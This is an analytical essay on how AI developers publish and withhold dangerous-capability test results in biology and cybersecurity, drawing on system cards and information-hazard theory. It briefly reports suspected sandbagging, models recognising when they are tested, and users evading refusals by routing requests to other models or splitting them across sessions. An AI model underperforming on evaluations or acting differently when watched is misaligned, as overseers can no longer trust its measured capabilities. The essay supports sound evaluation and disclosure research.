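# Selective disclosure of dangerous-capability findings: what AI developers publish, what they withhold, and what outsiders can check

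## Dangerous-capability tests and the reasons for holding details back

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. They publish some of their findings and withhold the rest. They have several reasons for this selective disclosure, and one test result from 2026 illustrates most of them.

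On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. It had tested Astra on 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question gives a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and four to ten statements. A model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.78%, while 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI published the number of questions, their format, the scoring rule and both scores, but not the questions themselves or Astra's answers.

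Other developers face the same decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos on the same test. SecureBio found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, outscored every expert who had taken that test. On a related set of 100 questions about human pathogens, all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored at least 48.3%, above the expert reference of 31%. These comparisons need some care because SecureBio's experts often answered only some of the questions. The virology test also leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a high score is evidence of practical laboratory knowledge but only indirect evidence of an ability to help build a weapon.

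### From a score to a safeguard

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. A capability test therefore aims to measure the most a model can do. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, and they develop prompts and tools to bring out its best performance, which is called elicitation.

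Besides question sets, which are relatively easy to run, Anthropic had specialists in biological and chemical defence develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its uplift. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave a median rating of 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time.

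A developer then has to decide how to act on such findings. It uses a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. For High in biology, it ran four tests, each with its own cutoff. The cutoff for the virology questions was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra cleared three of the four cutoffs once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. The Critical threshold covers models that can help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Astra fell short on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for Critical.

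Anthropic's two thresholds follow a similar division. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model and applies the matching protections, including real-time conversation filters and security controls against theft of the model. It judges that the model does not reach CB-2.

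Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes considerable judgement. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative", and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1. Developers can also change their thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new wording. A published statement that a model is below a threshold is therefore of little use without the threshold's text.

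Developers report these results in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with a model and covers that model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to release it. A risk report comes out periodically and covers the whole company. In it, the developer makes its case for how much catastrophic risk its models pose together, given the ways they could cause harm and the protections in place. Anthropic published its most recent risk report in August 2026, covering its models as of July 15. Its system cards then explain how each new model changes that assessment.

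### Hazards in true information

The main argument for leaving information out of these documents predates them. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside the harm done by falsehoods. He sorted the hazards by the form the information takes. Data hazards come from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while idea hazards come from general ideas that a well-prepared person could work out alone.

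An attention hazard is a type of information hazard that can exist even when all the relevant facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless possible methods, and pointing to an especially potent one shortens the search. In Bostrom's example, an adversary who sees defenders mostly discussing viral attacks may conclude that viruses are a promising option.

On this reasoning, even the sentence "our model outscores virologists" carries some hazard. The hazard is probably small by now, since so many models have publicly done the same, though Bostrom warned against assuming that further talk about a public idea is harmless. He also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, by his account a dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret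 Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not try to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his paper provides terms for discussing secrecy but does not make the case for it.

Shevlane and colleagues applied the idea to AI testing and listed four kinds of potentially hazardous information:

- Results. A striking result may show that a new offensive technology is possible and so draw investment into it. They repeated a remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it could work.
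- Evaluation datasets. Someone could train a model further on the test questions and so teach it the very skill that the test measures.
- Elicitation techniques. A prompt or training method that draws a dangerous ability out of one model may do the same with a similar model in worse hands.
- Trained models. Researchers sometimes build a dangerously capable model in order to study it, and the model is then a hazard itself. Where building it takes original research, the authors compared the work to "gain-of-function" experiments in virology.

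As an example of how developers might share results with each other, rather than with the public, Shevlane and colleagues also suggested reporting when a model has passed certain dangerous-capability thresholds, setting those thresholds high to avoid sharing granular information, and waiting until deployment to share more. They worried that a company that learned from a rival's early results that it was falling behind might cut corners on safety to catch up. Elsewhere in the same paper, they recommended that developers consider reporting evaluation results to outsiders, and listed the public among the possible audiences for risk assessments. OpenAI's card gives scores to two decimal places, which is far more granular than a list of thresholds passed, but it came out at release, when the suggested policy allows developers to share more.

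### Other reasons for withholding

Some of what developers hold back would help a competitor more than an attacker. Bostrom called this an intellectual property hazard, the risk that another firm obtains a company's know-how and weakens its position. The clearest example involves training data rather than a capability test. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's answers to questions about openness, Anthropic declined to name the five largest public datasets behind its model, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property, and scored 0 on that item. Capability results can also reveal commercial information, since dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability.

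Developers may also withhold details to protect their own systems. OpenAI built a test of 22 challenges around software of the sort it uses internally. Astra solved 10 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. OpenAI published these counts and the broad types of software but withheld the product names. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, meaning that no fix yet existed, and OpenAI was still disclosing them to the software's makers. The names would presumably also give an intruder some idea of what OpenAI runs. Anthropic disclosed less in its February 2026 risk report, where one entry in the table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]". The entry comes just before an appendix on the security of the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model. Its position suggests a security reason for the redaction, but readers can't confirm this because the title is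 redacted along with the text.

Another reason to withhold details is to keep a test usable. Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, so a question published today may turn up, with its answer, in the training data of next year's model, and the score would then partly measure memory. Shevlane and colleagues advised keeping some "held out" tests private for this reason. OpenAI has one, a set of 60 questions on hands-on biological knowledge that it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published. The same system card reports that Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component, even at the lowest effort setting. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI said that the results might be inflated, and built a second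 set from flaws disclosed after the model's training knowledge ended.

Partners may also have a claim to confidentiality. Three of OpenAI's newer biology tests rely on unpublished laboratory data from scientific collaborators. OpenAI names the company Velocity Bio as the source of one dataset, but describes the source of another, on how coronaviruses enter cells, only as an academic collaborator. OpenAI does not explain why, but the collaborator may want to publish the data first, and a laboratory that works with bat coronaviruses may also want to avoid attention.

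In practice, these reasons overlap. Withholding a question set can deny an attacker a training aid, keep the test fresh and respect a partner's property. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons led to the decision, or whether a commercial one would have been enough. Which omissions the hazard justifies therefore has to be answered separately.

### Full publication, silence and the ground between

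To check Astra's 55.78%, a reader would need the questions and answer key, the prompts and tools OpenAI used, and access to the model as OpenAI tested it, which for some tests was a helpful-only version. Shevlane and colleagues list all of these as hazards, under evaluation datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models. Publishing the details needed to check a finding would therefore often help an attacker too.

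The conflict is sharper in cybersecurity, where the best proof that a model can attack a system is the attack itself, and publishing it would let anyone use it. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser without giving it any hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. After 12 more hours it had a working attack on the official release. OpenAI withheld the product's name, the configuration and the mechanics of the attack because systems in use might remain unpatched. Readers therefore have to take OpenAI's word for the result, at least until a fix is out.

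However, many details help readers without helping attackers. On the 60 unpublished biology questions, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold. It refused many of the questions, and counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90.00%. Whether Astra reached the threshold therefore depends on how OpenAI treated refusals, and publishing that rule would not endanger anyone.

Selective disclosure is a middle course between publishing a dangerous-capability finding in full and keeping it secret. Full publication, with questions, transcripts and working exploits, would let anyone competent repeat the test, but it would also give malicious readers material they could use. Silence would deny attackers the details, but regulators, customers and other researchers would not know that the capability exists. Under selective disclosure, the developer reports that it ran a test, outlines the method,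 and states the result and what it did in response. It withholds details that would help someone reproduce the harm. The developer also chooses how much detail to give, since there are many levels between a bare risk rating and a full transcript.

A developer can easily withhold so much that its disclosure tells readers almost nothing. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, and in several places Anthropic's much longer card, in effect announced that a test had been run and had been informative but withheld the results. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 is more useful. Its testers found that the model would refuse a request about protein design and then answer it anyway while suggesting a safer alternative. They printed one such reply, replacing the purpose of the request and the tools the model had recommended with bracketed descriptions such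 as "[several examples of correct answers]". Readers can see the failure for themselves, but they have to trust SecureBio that the hidden answers were correct.

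## What published reports contain and what they leave out

A report on a dangerous capability can stop at any of several levels of detail, or disclosure layers. From the least specific to the most, they are:

1. Risk rating: the capability threshold that the developer thinks the model has reached. It tells a reader which safeguards to expect.
2. Qualitative finding: a description in words of what the model did well or badly.
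3. Category of method: the kind of test, such as a multiple-choice test or an exercise with experts. It tells a reader which ability the developer measured.
4. Score with a human baseline: the model's result next to that of people who took the same test.
5. Sample size, elicitation and uncertainty: the number of questions or participants, the effort that went into drawing out the model's best performance, and the range in which the true result probably lies. A reader needs these to judge how much weight a score can bear.
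6. Sample questions: a few items from the test, which show how hard and how relevant it is.
7. Full questions and transcripts: everything the testers asked and the model answered, which would let an outsider mark the test again.

Reports on biology usually give no detail beyond sample size and elicitation, and cover even those unevenly. Reports on cyberattacks often go further, because researchers can discuss a flaw openly once the software maker has fixed it. Developers also skip some layers of detail while publishing others. For one biology exercise in 2026, OpenAI published the number of experts and the style of their prompts, but described the result in words rather than numbers.

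### Risk ratings

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model High for biology and chemistry, Critical for cybersecurity, and High for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to do AI research. Readers can learn little about the model's ability from the biology rating, because OpenAI has given the same rating to models of very different ability. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, one of these was a 2025 assistant that carried out tasks on the web. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI also gave a High rating to all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and to GPT-6 Astra.

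Google words its ratings more cautiously. It published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety report. In a summary quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it "cannot rule out" that the model, without its safeguards, is approaching its first threshold for biological uplift and its first for cyber uplift. This could describe a model just short of a threshold, or one whose tests were too weak to show how close it was.

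A rating can also differ between two documents from the same company. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic judged in the system card that the model had not reached its threshold for speeding up AI research. A day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to say that the threshold had been met. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

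Developers can also revise ratings after release. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that fall, although employees kept finding problematic answers. If that is right, outsiders could not judge the change without knowing OpenAI's reasons for it.

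### Findings in words

OpenAI published only a verdict from its exercise on new biological threats. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked its usual restrictions. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist adversary looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" because it struggles to combine known concepts into a new threat.

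OpenAI explained why it left out the rest: "Publishing specific findings from this exercise could itself pose a safety risk". It was worried that publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

The description of the prompts matters a lot for interpreting the verdict, because the experts deliberately kept the prompts minimal instead of trying to get the model's best performance. The verdict is some evidence of what an amateur could get from the model, but much weaker evidence of what a determined specialist could get.

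Anthropic has said more about the weaknesses of Mythos 5.2. In the passages that thezvi quotes, it describes the model as highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. The model cites papers that are only shallowly relevant to the problem and overrates small variations on existing work. These details help readers understand why Anthropic rated the model below CB-2, its threshold for replacing scarce weapons specialists. They would also tell a malicious user which of its suggestions to double-check, though any competent user would probably notice these faults quickly.

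### Kinds of test

Multiple-choice tests measure a model's knowledge. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model and judge its answers. An uplift trial compares people who have access to the model with people who don't. In simulated laboratory work, the model plans and runs experiments in software. A cyber range is a mock computer network on which a model can attempt attacks.

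Uplift trials come closest to testing what the thresholds are about, which is whether a model makes a difference to someone who wants to do harm. They are also slow and expensive, and they used to be rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one trial by Anthropic and none by Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, although OpenAI had run an early trial of its own. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

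The newest OpenAI card has several tests of a different kind, which put the model to work on research problems. Turner quotes the descriptions of three:

- Bio-Probe tests whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it.
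- EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent new computational methods, for example to predict how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI grades the accuracy of each method and its novelty separately. It reasons that open-ended creativity might lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee.
- Sequitur Research, an outside firm, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could do alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from its own mistakes and check its findings. A real laboratory would need several weeks for the work. Nobody steered the model once a run had started, but the simulation gave it a well-equipped, advanced facility.

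OpenAI can describe the Sequitur test in this much detail partly because it uses harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. Readers therefore have to assume that skill with the harmless organisms carries over to the dangerous ones. A simulation also leaves out some of the practical difficulties of laboratory work, and few attackers would have access to an advanced facility.

Anthropic combines exercises like these with automated tests. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of its biological and chemical rating for Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic had apparently added no automated test for CB-2, the higher threshold, since the Claude Opus 4.8 card of May 2026. That card added a test in which the model designs RNA sequences. The reviewers could work out when tests were added because Anthropic names them in each card.

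Google has described its approach in more general terms. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a process of threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring, in which biologists on its staff, security experts and outside partners test the models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a November 2025 safety report that Google has since superseded, explains that its cyber work examines how much a model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack. Readers can learn from this what Google is worried about, which helps them judge whether a given test is relevant.

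### Scores and what to compare them with

Anthropic published many results from its expert exercise with Mythos 5.2. The exercise had two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, with 16 participants in each. According to the passages in thezvi, 13 participants in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

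These results are consistent with a model that saves experts a lot of time on plans that would be hard to carry out. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the participants were guessing what they could have done alone and the graders were also estimating. A control group without the model would give a more reliable answer.

Readers also need a threshold to interpret a score. OpenAI sets one of 80% for its unpublished biology questions, so readers can at least see whether a model is above or below it. The company has no threshold for the Sequitur test, and says so in the card. thezvi complains that Anthropic does not explain what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over CB-2. I think he is right that this is a serious gap, because without a cutoff a developer can always call a higher score "not yet high enough".

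In Google's Argon report, thezvi found scores he could not interpret. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always came out ahead. His clearest example was a test of flattery rather than of a dangerous capability, but a developer could present biology scores the same way.

Human experts are a steadier reference point, at least for question sets. SecureBio found that the pre-release GPT-5.5 beat its experts on tests of knowledge, but called the results less conclusive on two practical tests, one of carrying out biology tasks on a computer and one of designing proteins with specialised software. The next flagship again did well on every benchmark in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Once models beat the experts on knowledge tests, a further gain on those tests is weak evidence of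 added danger, and the less conclusive practical tests become more important.

### The conditions behind a score

OpenAI's October 2026 release of GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, shows how much test conditions can affect results. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no further training, and differs mainly in refusing fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it refused 9.4% of a set of unpublished biology questions, against 29.2% for Astra, and scored 78.3%, against Astra's 63.3%. OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers to each question.

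The test has 60 questions, so these scores equal 47 and 38 correct answers. The 80% threshold is 48, so GPT-Rosalind-6 fell one question short. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6's score rose to 85.0% (51 questions) and Astra's to 90.0% (54). Since the two models have identical weights, Astra would probably have got some of its refused questions wrong, so its adjusted score somewhat overstates its ability. Readers can work this out only because OpenAI published the number of questions, the refusal rates and the scoring rule.

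Results from small samples also need careful reading. If OpenAI marked Bio-Probe's 21 results as right or wrong, one result would move the score by almost five percentage points. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early uplift trial in which experts with a model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts with only the internet. For students, the gain was 0.25 points. OpenAI also reported that these effects were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. If it had left this out, readers could have taken the experts' gain as evidence that the model helped.

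Published uncertainty can also help critics challenge a developer's conclusions. thezvi objected to Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.2 was not doubling the pace of its AI research. He cited an estimate that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits, the factor was 2 or more. Anthropic's conclusion would have seemed more certain than it was if readers had seen only the 1.88.

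Some uncertainty is harder to put in numbers. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the biology tests OpenAI uses for its High threshold, and made only small progress on the tests for Critical. Sequitur found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the model as the best in the world for scientists, with a score 9 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's on a general science benchmark. thezvi suspects sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. But the tests may measure different skills, or the small drops may be noise.

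OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested. Anthropic found the same with Mythos 5.2, and thezvi reports a large increase in such signs for Argon. A developer that publishes these findings gives readers a reason to treat low scores on dangerous-capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

xAI's cards from 2025 mention another condition. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers both its consumer product and its service for businesses. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has a section on dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses, and states that xAI ran all its tests on a near-final version of the model. The version that customers received could therefore have differed a little from the one in the results.

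Developers sometimes correct such details later. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Bio, a test that SecureBio ran, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae explains that Astra could search the web during the test, while the comparison models could not. OpenAI lists changes at the top of the Astra card. Anthropic does the same in its card for Claude Mythos 5, where it added, two days after publication, a credit for CAIS's contribution to the virology test. These logs are easy to overlook, so a reader with an old copy of a card may be using a wrong number.

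### Questions and answers

Developers publish sample questions when the subject is harmless. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* announced that it would release 10 representative questions from a benchmark of biological data analysis and planned to give 50 to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Each question comes with data files, a case study of several pages and the results of expert review. A biologist can judge from ten questions whether the benchmark tests real skill, and future models will not have seen the rest.

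OpenAI disclosed more about its work on protein design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* accompanies a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. The company describes the design tasks it set and reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to five targets. It also acknowledges that the models are still clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure. Scientists would expect this much detail about a discovery. Yet SecureBio classes one of its own protein-design tests as dual-use, so the same field can contain both results to advertise and results to withhold.

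For hazardous questions, published reports usually include no full transcript and at most a redacted excerpt, such as the one in SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report.

### Why cyber reports can go further

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Naming the vulnerabilities used in such a test would tell attackers little they could not already find.

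Google published scores on three outside tests for Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model than Argon. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), the model scored 88.2% for finding flaws, 54.8% for determining whether attackers could exploit them, and 71.0% for fixing them. Google said it ran these tests without guardrails.

On ExploitGym, the test of exploitation, thezvi also reports that Mythos 5.2 succeeded on 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%, and warns that some of the tasks have no solution. Comparing this result with Carbon's is fair only if both developers used the same tasks, tools and time limits, so the scores alone don't establish that Carbon is the better attacker.

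The table compares the three developers' disclosures. Google's entry for expert testing comes from its general account of July 2026, not from the much longer Argon report.

| Kind of assessment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall biology rating | Risk rating: High (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Risk rating: below CB-2 (Mythos 5.2) | Risk rating: cannot rule out approaching the first threshold (Argon) |
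| Expert testing in biology | Qualitative finding: verdict of two experts (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Score and sample size: 16 participants per scenario (Mythos 5.2) | Category of method: staff biologists and outside partners |
| Tests on software flaws | Full questions: public benchmark of 41 known flaws (GPT-6 Astra) | Score and sample size: 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws (Mythos 5.2) | Score and test condition: 88.2%, without guardrails (Carbon) |

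The main reason for the difference is that people can repair software. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, an explanation of the flaw loses most of its value to attackers, though they can still use it against machines that nobody has updated. Vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates, and some biological hazards have no vaccine. A biological detail may therefore stay dangerous for many years, so a developer cannot simply wait until it is safe to publish.

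Developers can also publish more detail when they cooperate with software makers. Anthropic names a specific browser version, Firefox 147, among the tests in its card for Mythos 5.1. A Mozilla engineer described working with Anthropic all year to harden Firefox against the flaws Anthropic's models found. OpenAI, in contrast, did not name the browser that GPT-6 Astra broke into.

Developers can also restrict access to the abilities they describe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company would offer advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first, and Google is giving Carbon to selected defenders before anyone else. Someone who reads about a high score may therefore not be able to use the model that achieved it. The same applies to GPT-Rosalind-6, but restricting access to a model does not contain a hazardous biological detail that has already been published.

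A model may have memorised a known flaw but cannot have memorised a new one. However, the developer has to withhold details of a new flaw until someone repairs it, so Anthropic's claims about new flaws are vaguer. It cites a security firm's finding that every other frontier model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found, but Help Net Security notes that the firm is unnamed. A developer that has to withhold a finding can publish a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that outsiders can check that the text has not changed once it is safe to release.

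Even in cybersecurity, more detail about scores has not made the ratings much easier to follow. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 cannot carry out cyber operations completely and autonomously, which its next threshold requires. thezvi asks, as he does about biology, what result would have changed Anthropic's mind.

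## Which omissions the hazard justifies

A developer that withholds a detail because it is dangerous relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The detail would help an attacker.
2. The attacker could not easily get it elsewhere.
3. Defenders and reviewers lose less from its absence than attackers would gain from its publication.
4. Nobody can undo publication.

The hazard argument has to be made separately for each detail withheld. A developer may have good reason to withhold a model's answer about a pathogen but no reason to withhold the number of questions in the same test. Developers sometimes give one reason for many omissions. When OpenAI withheld the results of its exercise on new biological threats with GPT-6.2 Astra, it gave a single reason for all the "specific findings", so readers cannot tell whether each of them was dangerous.

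### Objections and replies

A biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge, so a written detail may help an attacker very little. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift trials. Many of them found tasks without physical work, such as writing a plan, "highly dubious" as stand-ins for a realistic attack. A leaked answer to such a task would presumably be of limited use too. But some written details, such as advice on why an experiment failed, do substitute for skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives as examples of hazardous information detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon or completing a critical step of an attack, and detailed, little-known facts about specific pathogens, but a typical system card contains very little of either.

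Even a detail that does fit may already be in the scientific literature. Anthropic has replied to similar objections that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information. An answer that experts have marked as correct would spare an attacker from having to sort good advice from bad, even if every fact in it was already online. Anthropic adds that a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck. That is a good reason to restrict access to a model but a weak reason to cut material from the report on it, since a published transcript cannot help in real time either.

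An attacker could also put the test questions to the model directly, but public versions refuse many of them. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests. Developers often test versions that refuse much less, so their transcripts contain answers that an ordinary user could not get.

Attackers can use another company's model, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from regions Anthropic does not serve. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model. How easily attackers can get a detail therefore depends on the most permissive capable model on the market, and a developer's case for withholding will weaken as such models improve.

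Missing details can seriously weaken a review. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside experts need the evidence to avoid both too little caution and too much. They also point to companies that used flawed or selective evidence to support safety claims. Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. AI developers also report on their own products and have a commercial interest in the results. The usual proposal is for a developer to show the hazardous details to a few trusted reviewers and publish the rest. This restores some of the scrutiny, but a few reviewers will miss some errors that a whole field would catch.

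A developer should withhold a detail if *p* × *H* is greater than *V*, where *p* is the probability that publishing the detail leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, *H* is the harm of that attack, and *V* is the detail's value to honest readers. But nobody can measure *p* when it is very small, and *H* may be enormous. If an attack could kill a million people, a one-in-a-million chance of causing it amounts to one expected death. A developer could use numbers like these to justify withholding anything, even a sample size. It should therefore have to explain how an attacker would use the detail before it cites how large the catastrophe could be.

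A developer that withholds a detail can usually publish it later, but one that publishes it can never take it back. Withholding can still have permanent effects. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, because anyone may have copied the files. A critic who could have shown that the release was unsafe would have needed the test details beforehand. The hazard therefore supports delaying publication rather than permanent secrecy, and only if the developer later reconsiders whether to publish. The repair of a software flaw provides a natural date for doing so, but for a biological detail the developer would have to set one.

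### Five hard examples

The hazard does not justify withholding a test's sample size. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its private tests for Claude Opus 4 had 33 questions. An attacker can do nothing with that number, but a reader can use it to work out that each question is worth about three percentage points.

The hazard does little to justify leaving out a confidence interval. Anyone with access to the model can ask the same question several times and find out whether it sometimes does much better than its average, so publishing a wide interval would give a malicious user little extra encouragement to keep trying. In 2025, Google published labelled intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on a virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic left them out for versions of the same test. Google's disclosure makes it hard to argue that the other two companies' intervals were too dangerous to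 publish.

A private test question is a harder case because the full question and a correct answer may satisfy all four premises, though a redacted version usually doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues wrote an imaginary example that blacked out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but kept the structure of the task. They also gave the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty, which was in the 54th percentile. This shows readers what kind of work the test requires without giving an attacker usable instructions. For some questions the structure itself may be the dangerous idea, and then the developer should choose a different example.

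The hazard of naming an agent class depends on what else the developer discloses about it. Under the STREAM standard, a report must at least state the kind of misuse a test addresses, such as whether it involves known or new agents, or viruses or bacteria. This tells an attacker almost nothing, since governments already publish export-control lists that name dangerous agents. The hazard grows when the class is narrow and the developer links it to a striking result. For example, a report that the model was unusually good at one kind of work on one small family of viruses would point an attacker to a promising combination.

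Developers already disclose that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's system card for *GPT-5.5 Instant* says the model is the first in its Instant series that the company treats as High for both cybersecurity and biology. This disclosure might help an attacker choose which model to try, but the model's general test scores would do much the same. Customers and governments need it to know which safeguards to expect. The case for delay is stronger when a model is the first anywhere to show a new kind of dangerous ability, because knowing that the ability is possible may be the most valuable part of the finding. Even then, the developer could publish once its safeguards are in place.

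### Harmless details that add up

A detail that passes these tests on its own may fail them when combined with other published details. Suppose that one system card names a family of viruses, another names a stage of laboratory work at which the model beats experts, and an outside tester describes the style of request that the model tends not to refuse. Each detail alone would help an attacker little, but together they suggest where to start, which model to use and how to phrase the requests.

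Anthropic met a similar problem when it looked for misuse. A buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, and hid where they were going. Anthropic found him hard to detect because his price requests, tender documents and supplier searches looked "individually mundane". A weapons group in Yemen split its work over many sessions so that no single one would reveal its purpose. These cases involve requests to a model, but a reviewer who judges a report's published details one at a time can also miss what they reveal together.

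A developer should therefore have someone read a new report alongside everything already public on the subject, including the reports of outside testers. The STREAM standard makes this a little more important because it gives credit only for information in the model report itself, which saves readers, including attackers, from searching through several papers. The added risk is probably small, since most of the information concerns how the developer ran its tests.

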